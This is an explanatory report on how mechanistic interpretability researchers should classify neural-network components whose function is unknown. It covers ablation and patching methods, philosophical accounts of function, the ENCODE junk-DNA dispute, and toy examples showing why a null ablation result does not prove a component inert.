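# How to treat parts of a neural network whose function is unknown

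## What the components of a model are, and how one is left unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning in which researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network as it runs, to try to work out how the network computes its outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets the network's weights, often billions of them. Nobody writes the resulting program or has a specification to check it against. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

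In this report, a component is any part of a model that a researcher can single out and change, from one weight to a group of connected parts. A component is unexplained if there is no tested explanation of its role, whether or not anyone has shown that it matters. A study may explain a few dozen components of a model and leave the rest unexplained.

### The running vector

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) that starts as an embedding, a learned code for the token at that position. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector.

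Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. If h₀ is the embedding, and a and m are the updates from the two halves of each layer, then after L layers the stream is

h = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

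The a terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one, extracts information from the stream at each of those positions, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. A layer has several heads working in parallel. Elhage and colleagues showed that the layer's output is exactly the sum of its heads' separate outputs, so a researcher can remove one head's contribution without changing those of the other heads in that layer.

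The m terms come from a block called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, sets how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds back to the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its overall size, then multiplies it by a final matrix to get the next-token scores, called logits. Because the stream is a sum, we can work out how much a given component contributed to a given logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that the logits split cleanly into one contribution per layer output if the divisor is fixed at its value in the actual run. Fixing the divisor matters a little, because deleting a component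 changes the size of the stream and so rescales all the other contributions.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons respond to several things with no visible connection, which makes them hard to use as the unit of study. Early work used them because they look like the natural unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. The problem affects a large share of the model, since MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads are no better as units of study.

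Bereska and Gavves review several explanations of why single neurons often don't match single concepts. The network may represent a concept as a direction in activation space, which combines many neurons and need not line up with any one of them. Noise during training may spread a concept over several neurons. The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and stores them in overlapping combinations. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Overlapping concepts interfere with one another, which the network can tolerate when each concept occurs rarely. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is true of networks or merely a useful way to think about them.

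The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool that researchers have built on it. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. For an activation x, the first layer of the SAE computes how strongly each latent is present, with most of the strengths at zero, and the second layer adds up the corresponding directions:

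x = (b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m) + e

Here f is the strength of a latent, d is its direction and b is a constant offset. The part in brackets is the reconstruction, and the last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part that the dictionary does not capture. Researchers often call a latent a feature once they recognise a common theme in the inputs that activate it.

The equation always balances because e is defined as the difference between the other two quantities. Nothing is therefore lost as long as e stays in the sum, but performance can get worse when a researcher drops e and runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction alone. Sharkey and colleagues report one such test on GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. Performance fell by 10% with SAEs trained on text from the task, and by 40% with SAEs trained on the full range of text.

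### Circuits and how to test them

Researchers look for circuits to learn how a model's parts work together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. Calling a subgraph a circuit also means claiming that it carries out a particular behaviour.

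In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a small example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the mixture of the two embeddings into a higher logit for "Prize". In this example, "everything else doesn't matter", but they warn that real circuits are much messier.

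Ablation is the standard way to check a claim of that kind. The researcher replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no information about the current input, runs the rest of the model, and measures what changes. Three replacement values are common. The crudest is zero. The average of the component's output over a dataset is slightly more principled, in Heimersheim and Nanda's view, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. The third is the component's output on some other input, a method called resample ablation. The same component can appear important with one replacement value and unimportant with another.

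Researchers test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it at once. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the full model's behaviour. A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the prompts tested, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim it is the smallest circuit that can.

Activation patching is similar to ablation but more controlled, because the researcher carefully chooses the input that supplies the replacement activations. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its stored counterpart, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the landmark makes a difference.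 Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, so this doesn't reveal components that handle the language or the kind of question. In another of their examples, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden would miss any part of the model that establishes that the answer is a country.

It also matters which run receives the patch. Putting activations from a broken prompt into a working one tests whether a component is necessary, while the reverse patch tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In the Nobel example, with random words as the broken prompt, the test of necessity identifies both the head and the neuron. The test of sufficiency identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head brings back "Nobel" without "Peace", which is not enough to produce "Prize". So the head gives a null result, meaning the researcher detects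 no change, in the second test even though the circuit needs it.

The Nobel head carries half of the relevant information, even though patching it does not change the output. This conflicts with the most natural reading of an unchanged output. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives that reading when it describes patching in the restoring direction, taking an unchanged output to mean that "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

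### Direct and total effect

An ablation can also measure either a component's direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is the change the component makes to the model's output through its own contribution alone, while the researcher keeps the outputs of all later components as they were in the original run. The total effect also includes the changes that the ablation causes in later components.

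*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token, yet ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Suppose the logit starts at 10.0. Removing the head's contribution while freezing the other components lowers it to 9.5. If the later components are allowed to recompute, they restore 0.3 and the logit ends at 9.8. A researcher who measured only the effect of ablation would therefore judge the head less than half as important as one who measured only its direct effect.

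A component can also have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters when they ablated its layers one at a time. Early components affect the prediction mainly by supplying input to later ones. Components at earlier positions in the text have no direct effect on the current prediction, because their output can reach it only through an attention head.

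### Three ways to end up unexplained

Some components stay unexplained because nobody can say what activates them. Researchers usually collect the inputs on which a component is most active and look for what those inputs have in common, but sometimes they find nothing. The component may mix several concepts, or track one that people have no word for, a possibility that Barez and colleagues include in their definition of a concept. It may also respond mainly to the model's own intermediate results, in which case studying the input text will not help much. McGrath and colleagues suspect this of certain late MLP layers that lower the score of whichever token has the highest score.

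A missing label is a gap in the description of a component and doesn't show how much the component affects the output. Researchers can describe a component by what it changes downstream as well as by what activates it, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend doing both. A neuron may reliably raise the logits of a recognisable family of words, but at times that look random. Researchers can then describe its effect but not what activates it.

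Other components are unexplained because they fall outside every circuit that anyone has found. Researchers usually know that ablating such a component, along with everything else outside a circuit, left the behaviour roughly intact. That result applies only to the group of components ablated together, for one behaviour and one set of prompts. The component may serve a behaviour that nobody has studied yet, since researchers have mapped circuits for a limited number of behaviours and most discovery methods trace how the model arrives at a single token. Barez and colleagues also caution that a circuit may capture only part of the computation behind the behaviour it is meant to explain.

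The last group is whatever a decomposition fails to reproduce, the e in the SAE equation. Unlike a head or a neuron, this remainder is not defined by the architecture. It is a different vector at every token, and it depends on the SAE as much as on the model, since another dictionary would leave a different remainder. Some circuit studies include it in the graph as an "error node" so that the sums are exact. Sharkey and colleagues call this an inadequate solution, because the error nodes then contain "everything else". The remainder is also not just noise, since part of it can be predicted from the activation itself.

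The categories overlap. A latent can have a large measured effect inside a circuit and still have no label, and a neuron can have a good label without belonging to any known circuit.

At the end of a study, a researcher has to record each unexplained component as inert, functional, or unknown. Calling a component inert permits deleting it, or leaving it out of an audit and treating the explanation as complete. Calling it functional means the explanation is incomplete, which justifies further work and rules out deletion in the meantime. If its role is recorded as unknown, the component stays in the model and on the list of open items, and the next step is to choose an experiment that could show whether it has a function.

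The choice matters for safety work. Barez and colleagues count verifying that a model lacks a capability among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. An auditor who labels every unexplained component inert has assumed much of what the audit was supposed to establish, while one who treats them all as functional may never finish. Which of the three answers does the evidence allow for a given component, and who has to produce more evidence before the answer changes?

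## What "function" and "inert" mean

Philosophers of biology use "function" in two main senses. A part's function may be what it contributes to something the whole system can do, or it may be the effect that explains why the part is there. A component can have a function in one sense but not the other. Ablating a component gives direct evidence of what it contributes now, but not of how it came to be there.

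### Function as causal role

Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, starts from how scientists explain a complicated ability of a system. They break it into simpler abilities of the system's parts and describe how those parts are organised. His example is an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks follow a set order. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whichever of them we use to explain how the line makes the product.

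Cummins turns this into a definition. A part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis A of how s manages to do G, if and only if

- x can do F in s, and
- A adequately explains how s does G, and relies partly on x's ability to do F.

A part has a function only relative to some capacity and some explanation of it. The heart functions as a pump relative to the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. It also makes a noise, but explanations of what the body can do don't normally rely on the noise. Cummins imagines one that does, in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound and the heartbeat makes the combined sound throb. He grants that this is all true, but it explains a noise by smaller noises. He thinks such analyses are worth giving only when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability of the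 whole and different in kind, so that much of the explanation lies in how the parts are organised. He thinks it can be more or less appropriate to speak of functions.

Interpretability researchers already use "function" in much this sense. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats function as the role a neuron, layer or circuit plays in a mechanism through its activity. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex networks much as biologists study organisms, because training gives components specialised roles that the programmers usually did not anticipate.

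Cummins also points out that an assembly line may make several products, and a worker who is irrelevant to one may have a function in making another. Similarly, an attention head outside the circuit for one behaviour may have a function in another, so the claim that it has no function is incomplete until someone specifies the capacity.

### Function as selected effect

The rival account goes back to Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973). For Wright, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Cummins objected that this "because" needs explaining as much as "function" does, and later philosophers explained it through a history of selection.

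Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a definition from her 1984 book. Roughly, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. A thing can also derive a function from whatever made it. If a device has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by producing items of a certain kind, those items also have the function F. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, ties the definition to biology, so that a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Her full definition, which Buller quotes in *Etiological Theories of Function* (1998), refers to how earlier items of the same type contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors.

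Under these definitions, a part can have a function it cannot perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that opens nothing is still for opening cans. Cummins's definition does not allow this, because it requires the part to be able to perform its function. Millikan also objects that Cummins's definition arguably gives clouds the function of making rain in the water cycle, though clouds have no purpose. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (Garson, 2016) adds that selection distinguishes functions, such as a nose's role in breathing, from lucky accidents, such as its holding up a pair of glasses.

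A drawback of the selected-effect account is that function depends entirely on the past. Millikan accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of you, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained model. Every ablation would have the same result in both networks, but only a neuron in the trained one could have a selected-effect function. So experiments on the finished weights can't by themselves establish a neuron's function in this sense. A researcher would also need evidence about training, such as the data and saved copies of the weights from earlier stages.

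### Reused parts and by-products

A neuron might track whether the current token is inside quotation marks because, during training, this helped the model predict the closing mark. If developers later put the model into a program that wraps every user's message in quotation marks, the neuron would then help the model distinguish the user's words from the program's instructions, even though no weight has changed.

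On Cummins's account, the neuron keeps its old function and gains a new one relative to the new capacity. On the selected-effect account, its function is still only to predict closing marks, and its new use is a lucky accident. It could gain a new function on this account if the developers kept training the model in the new setting and training preserved the neuron's weights because they help there. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a similar argument about whole models. People can put a thing to a new use until that use becomes its function, as happened with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy.

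A by-product is harder to classify. Training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness may survive. For example, a neuron might respond to the names of months and raise the logits of numbers, which helps predict dates. Its output vector might also point slightly towards the token "violin" if the training text gave too little pressure to correct this. Ablating the neuron would then lower the logit of "violin" whenever a month appears, so the effect is real and repeatable.

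On the selected-effect account, raising "violin" is not a function of the neuron, just as making noise is not a function of the heart. On the causal-role account, whether it is a function depends on what we want to explain. We don't need this effect to explain how the model predicts dates. But if the small push tips the model into writing "violin" on some prompt, an explanation of that mistake has to include it. Cummins treats capacities as more or less the same as dispositions, so his definition does not exclude a tendency to make mistakes. The explanation would be short, though, so by his own standard there would be little point in calling the push a function.

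A part of a network has a causal role if it contributes to one of the model's capacities, but a part can also affect the output without doing so. An auditor has to care about both kinds of part, because a by-product that occasionally produces a harmful answer is harmful whether or not it counts as a function.

### Does gradient training select?

Selected-effect functions exist in networks only if training is the right kind of process. In gradient descent, the program measures the model's prediction error L (the loss) on a batch of text and works out how much L would change with a small change in each weight. For weight number i, call that slope gᵢ. The program then changes every weight at once, by −ηgᵢ, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation the loss changes by

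ΔL ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_n²)

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection. Weight configurations that lower the error tend to survive training, much as traits that raise fitness tend to persist, so a configuration's function is what it contributes to lowering the error.

The obvious difference is that gradient descent involves no competition between variants. In natural selection, variants arise and some leave more descendants than others. In gradient descent, there is only one network, and the program calculates how to change it instead of trying alternatives and rejecting the worse ones. *Learning and selection* (2008) concludes that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not.

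Garson drops reproduction from the biological account of function. Synapses do not copy themselves, but the brain keeps some and loses others, and he thinks this is enough to give the survivors functions. He still requires some items in a population to last better than others. If the population is the weights of one network, ordinary gradient training doesn't obviously meet this requirement, because it adjusts all the weights and discards none. The theory would fit better if the developers pruned the network afterwards and kept only the weights that helped.

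Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also does not require a population. He requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the ones shortly before it. His example is a single lock with 23 lettered wheels. Guessing all the letters again every second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a given phrase, but keeping each correct letter once it appears would take about ten minutes. Arthur includes neural networks among his examples of cumulative selection, but his condition of random variation does not fit them well. The training program usually chooses the text for each batch at random, but it calculates each update to the network's weights to reduce the error.

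Adjusting all the weights together raises a separate problem, about credit. The slope gᵢ describes a change in one weight while the rest stay put, and then the rest move as well. A more accurate estimate of the change in loss has a second term:

ΔL ≈ −η Σ gᵢ² + ½η² Σ gᵢHᵢⱼgⱼ

Here Hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of changing weight i depends on weight j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Each interaction depends on both weights, so there is no unique way to divide the improvement among individual weights. Small steps make the second sum small, but the problem returns over many steps, because the slope for each weight comes to depend on how the others have changed.

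Gradient descent fits Wright's formula well in one respect, because it adjusts each weight according to that weight's estimated effect on the loss. This explains why a neuron's weights have the values they do, but the neuron itself exists because the developers chose a layer of a certain width. Ordinary training would leave it in place even if it never became useful.

Millikan's idea of derived functions may avoid the question of whether gradient descent selects anything. A training program is a tool for producing good predictors, so the model it produces could derive the function of predicting text from the program's function. This works less well for a single neuron, because the program would have to work normally by producing neurons of that kind, and training from a different random start might divide the work among neurons differently.

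Researchers can investigate an unexplained component without resolving this. For that purpose, it is better to define "function" as causal role, because researchers can test a component's causal role on the finished model and an auditor mainly wants to know what the model can do now. The training history can still suggest which roles to test for.

### The ENCODE dispute

Geneticists have already had a large public argument about unexplained parts of the genome. In 2012, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. The paper came from ENCODE, an international project to catalogue the working elements of human DNA. Only a percent or two of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had regarded most of the rest as junk.

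The 80% figure depended on a working definition of "functional element." A stretch of DNA counted if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein, or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. One such event in one type of cell was enough.

Graur and colleagues replied in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), using "function" in the selected-effect sense. If a stretch of DNA has a function, some mutations in it will do harm, and selection will tend to remove them. The stretch should then change more slowly over evolutionary time than DNA without a function. They estimated that under 10% of the genome is conserved in this way. If the 80% figure were right in their sense, at least 70% of the genome would have functions that no mutation could ever damage.

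Doolittle's *Is Junk DNA Bunk?* (2013) centers on a thought experiment in which ENCODE's tests are run on organisms with very different genome sizes. A pufferfish has far less DNA than a human and a lungfish has far more, but genome size has little to do with how complex an organism is. If the number of "functional elements" stayed roughly constant across these species, most of the lungfish's extra DNA would look like junk, or at best like structural filler. If the number rose with genome size, there would be three possible explanations. Lungfish could be more complex than we are, which few would believe, the tests could be picking up many sites that biologists would not normally call functional, or larger genomes could spread the same work over more DNA. Doolittle thought there were good cases for the last two.

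ENCODE later conceded a good deal to its critics. In *Defining Functional DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2014), Kellis and colleagues, writing for the consortium, acknowledged that biochemically active regions cover much more of the genome than conserved ones do. They recommended combining biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence, and they considered the maps themselves far more important than any interim estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

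Graur and colleagues also criticised ENCODE's methods, but most of the gap between 80% and 10% came from the different definitions of function. Most of the genome could be biochemically active even if selection maintains only a small part of it. ENCODE's test was also weaker than Cummins's causal-role account, which would require the binding to help explain a capacity of the cell or the organism. By a test like ENCODE's, nearly every neuron in a language model would have a function, because nearly every neuron is active on some input.

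The comparison with networks is limited, and the percentages certainly don't carry over. Biologists have a good explanation of how useless material builds up in genomes, which gain DNA over time, partly from sequences that spread by copying themselves, whereas a network's developers fix the number of weights before training starts. Biologists can also look for conservation across species with a shared ancestry. But two training runs from different random starts have no shared ancestry, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other.

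Researchers have much better access to a neural network than geneticists have to a person's genome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight, can intervene anywhere to arbitrary precision, and can repeat an experiment exactly. A geneticist cannot delete stretches of a person's DNA one after another and see what happens. So network researchers have less excuse for stopping once they find that a part is active.

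### From information to causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that lie between activity and function. The weakest is that information is present, meaning a researcher can recover it from the activations, even if the model never uses it. A stronger claim is that later computations use the information. Researchers test this by removing or altering the information and checking whether the later computations change as expected.

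A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. A claim about its causal role also specifies the operation it performs. Hu and colleagues stress that the same ablation result may fit several accounts of that operation.

Experiments on zebra finches illustrate the difference. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The region therefore looks essential in one experiment and dispensable in the other. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the result reflects how the rest of the brain reacts as well as what the region does.

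To establish a causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation first and deriving predictions from it, including predictions about what should *not* change. For example, if the quotation-mark neuron's role is to track quotation marks, switching it on artificially in ordinary prose should raise the logit of a closing quotation mark and leave the logits of most other punctuation unchanged. If it instead makes the model more confident in whatever it was about to write, switching it on should have broader effects. Ablating it could worsen the prediction of closing marks in both cases.

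Hu and colleagues don't require researchers to establish these claims in order. If an ablation shows that a neuron matters before anyone has identified any information in it, the neuron is causally relevant but still unexplained.

### Grades of inertness

"Inert" is as incomplete as "functional" until someone adds the conditions. Write M(x) for the model's full output on input x, meaning all its logits, and M₋c(x) for the output after ablating component c. There are then at least four things that "c has no effect" could mean:

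- No effect on any possible input: M₋c(x) = M(x) for every x the model can accept.
- No effect on a given distribution: the same equation holds for every x that the chosen source of inputs can produce, but it may fail elsewhere.
- No effect on a given measure: some summary of the output, such as the highest-scoring token or the average loss, stays the same, though the logits themselves may move.
- No effect when removed singly: the output stays the same while every other component is in place, but ablating c makes a difference once certain others are gone.

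If removing a component has no effect for any possible input, it has no effect on any particular distribution of inputs. A removal that leaves the logits unchanged also can't change any measure computed from them. But removing a component alone, even on every input, doesn't show what happens when others are removed with it. The strongest claim that a component is inert would therefore cover all inputs, the full output and every combination of other removals.

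Running examples cannot show that a part is inert on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens. Sometimes it can be proved from the weights, for instance when a neuron's output vector is exactly zero.

A small network shows how far the grades can come apart. It has two inputs, u and v, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" only when u is 1 and v is 0. Five neurons read the inputs:

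A = max(0, u)

B = max(0, u)

C = max(0, u + v − 1)

D = max(0, v)

E = max(0, u + v − 2)

A sixth neuron, H = max(0, 1 − A − B), is active only when A and B are both silent. The score is

y = 1 − H − C + 0.2D + E

and the network answers "yes" if y is above 0.5. For the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the scores are 0, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so all four answers are correct. The table shows what happens when a researcher sets one neuron at a time to zero.

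| Neuron removed | Change in the score | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | none |
| B | none | none |
| C | rises by 1 on (1,1) | wrong on (1,1) |
| D | falls by 0.2 whenever v is 1 | none |
| E | none | none |

A and B are each inert when removed singly, because the answer and the exact score stay the same on every possible input. Removing both makes the network answer "no" to everything. C blocks a "yes" on the input (1,1), so it is inert on any set of tests that leaves that input out. D is inert if we measure the answer but not if we measure the score. It resembles the violin effect, since it nudges the score towards "yes" on two inputs where the right answer is "no".

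E is inert on every possible input because u + v is never more than 2, so E is never above zero. It stays inert whichever other parts are removed. Even so, E has a working connection to the output, so forcing its activation to 1 on the input (0,0) would change the answer to "yes".

The result for A also depends on the replacement value. A averages 0.5 over the four inputs. If the researcher replaces A with that average instead of zero, the score on (0,1) rises to 0.7 and the network gets the answer wrong.

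Suppose the researcher sets neurons A to E to zero one at a time, tests only (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and looks only at the answers. All five neurons give a null result. If the researcher therefore deleted all five, the network could never output "yes".

### Inert, dispensable and unexplained

A component is dispensable if removing it barely worsens performance on the chosen measure. A dispensable component can still contribute to the network's computation. A and B each pass on the value of u whenever the network runs, but either can be removed because the other still passes it on. C could look dispensable because the input it matters for is rare. If (1,1) came up once in a thousand inputs, removing C would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, even though the network needs C to get that input right. Average accuracy would be the wrong measure for an auditor worried about (1,1).

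Whether a component is unexplained depends on what researchers know about it, so its status can change even if the model doesn't. E is inert but explained, since we know exactly why it never responds. In practice, people confuse the three terms when they find that removing an unexplained neuron has little effect, call it "inert", and leave out the inputs, the measure and the kind of ablation on which the finding depends.

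## What follows when removing a component changes nothing

A researcher ablates a neuron, sees no change in the output and concludes that the neuron is inert. The conclusion needs four premises besides the null result:

1. The ablation removed what the component contributes.
2. No other component made up for the loss.
3. The measure would have registered a change.
4. The test inputs included those on which the component matters.

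If all four premises hold, the component is inert for the behaviour and the kind of input tested. If one fails, a working component can give the same null result. In the small network described earlier, this happened with neurons A (premise 2), D (premise 3) and C (premise 4). Self-repair is a common reason premise 2 fails in language models.

The first premise may fail, although it looks like the safest of the four. The researcher carries out the ablation and can see that the component's values have changed, but the information in those values may survive elsewhere in the same layer, or the replacement value may supply what the component used to supply. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an ablation supports a claim about only one kind of edit, one measure and one set of prompts. They compare a model's hidden structure to a magnetised iron filing, which looks and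 weighs the same as an ordinary one but behaves differently near a magnet.

### Deleting a direction can leave the information behind

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from a model's activations, for example whether the text so far contains an odd number of 1s. A linear probe uses a weighted sum, so its weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers often go on to delete that direction and check whether the model can still do its task. If ŵ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces the activation h with

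h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

A model can use a variable even when removing a component that encodes it hardly changes accuracy, although people usually infer the opposite. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-coordinate example. Suppose a layer stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on h′ reads y from the second coordinate with no loss of accuracy. Although the layer still contains y, the model's performance collapses if the rest of the model reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second.

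The null result in this example correctly shows that the model doesn't use the first coordinate. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't use y either, because it may depend on y completely. So a researcher has to decide whether the claim is about a direction or about the variable that the probe read from it.

Jiang's remedy is to train a fresh probe after the ablation. The main experiments used five types of small four-layer model: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. The models learned three tasks, which were to track whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s so far (parity), the combined effect of a series of permutations of three objects, and how deeply brackets are nested.

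The fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in every combination Jiang checked. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation for the transformer on brackets, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. Of 60 training runs, 58 stayed within 0.02 of their original probe accuracy after losing one direction.

To remove the variable more thoroughly, Jiang used an existing method called iterative nullspace projection. It fits a probe, deletes the probe's direction, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a set limit. Jiang then deleted all the collected directions at once while the model ran. Deleting dozens of directions can damage a model whichever ones they are, so the comparison was with random subspaces of the same size. The measure was

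relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

which equals 1 when the model is reduced to guessing.

Deleting one direction lowered performance by 0 to 4.9% on parity and permutations. Deleting the whole set lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces lowered it by at most 3.9%. The size of the gap between deleting one direction and deleting the whole set is a little uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper lists single-direction drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with a maximum of 4.9%.

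Mamba on parity was the exception, with a drop that averaged 46% but varied widely between runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions left a newly trained probe scoring 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the model lost no accuracy. This was the only null result in these small-model experiments that came with a check that the variable had been removed.

Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the tasks and then repeated the erasure. On parity, the erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba. Erasing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03.

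Deleting one direction had reduced the pretrained Mamba's performance on parity by only 0.02%, partly because this direction carried no more of the variation in the activations than a random direction would, so deleting it removed very little. Jiang fits probes to activations rescaled so that all coordinates vary equally, and converting the result back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results when the direction carries less than three times the variance of a random one. By contrast, copying the whole activation at a late layer of this Mamba from one input into another restored 97.5% of the difference in the correct answer's logit.

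A null result can also come from ablating in the wrong place. The code for a Mamba block returns two vectors whose sum is the residual stream, and a researcher who stores only one of them gets the stream as it was a block earlier. The researcher may then probe one vector but edit another. The choice of layer can also be arbitrary. On the bracket task, probes were perfect at several consecutive layers, so the "best" layer varied from run to run. In the four-layer Mamba, ablating the probe's direction reduced performance by 12–14% at one such layer and had no effect at the next.

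These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the results for the pretrained models vary a lot between runs (0.71 ± 0.35 for Pythia on parity). Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the procedure hit its limit of 256 directions, so the measured drops probably understate the effect of complete erasure. The comparison is weaker on brackets because removing random subspaces of that size already lowered Pythia's accuracy by 0.42. The method also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so even the parity run that lost no accuracy may have kept the variable in a nonlinear form.

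Jiang's results show that a null result from deleting one direction is uninformative about the variable until someone refits the probe once. They do not show that most null results are wrong.

### The replacement value can decide the result

Besides zero, the mean and a value resampled from another input, researchers who ablate a whole head or neuron can use the constant that hurts the model least, which is called optimal ablation. The four can disagree even in very simple cases. Take three components:

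- P outputs 3 on every input, and later layers need that constant.
- Q outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and later layers use only its square.
- A is the neuron from the earlier small network, which copies an input that B also copies.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | error | no error | no error | no error |
| Q | error | error | no error | no error |
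| A | no error | error | error | no error |

P always outputs 3, so replacing its output with its mean, or with its output on another input, changes nothing. Replacing Q's output with its mean gives 0, which Q never outputs and whose square is wrong. Resampling A's output from another input sometimes gives 1 when the current input is 0, so the network then uses a wrong value.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. Its weights were compiled from a short program, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces the connection's value with its value on another input, so nothing changes, but zero ablation sets the value to zero and breaks the model.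 Earlier researchers had scored three circuit-finding algorithms, which used resampling or an approximation to it, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and all three seemed to make mistakes. They made none when Miller and colleagues had them all ablate connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling requires.

When every prompt calls for a name, mean and resample ablation can therefore miss a component that establishes that a name should come next, the same limit described earlier for activation patching. Miller and colleagues consider the ablation part of the task's definition, so they do not call this an error. In their view, a researcher who wants that component in the circuit should use zero ablation.

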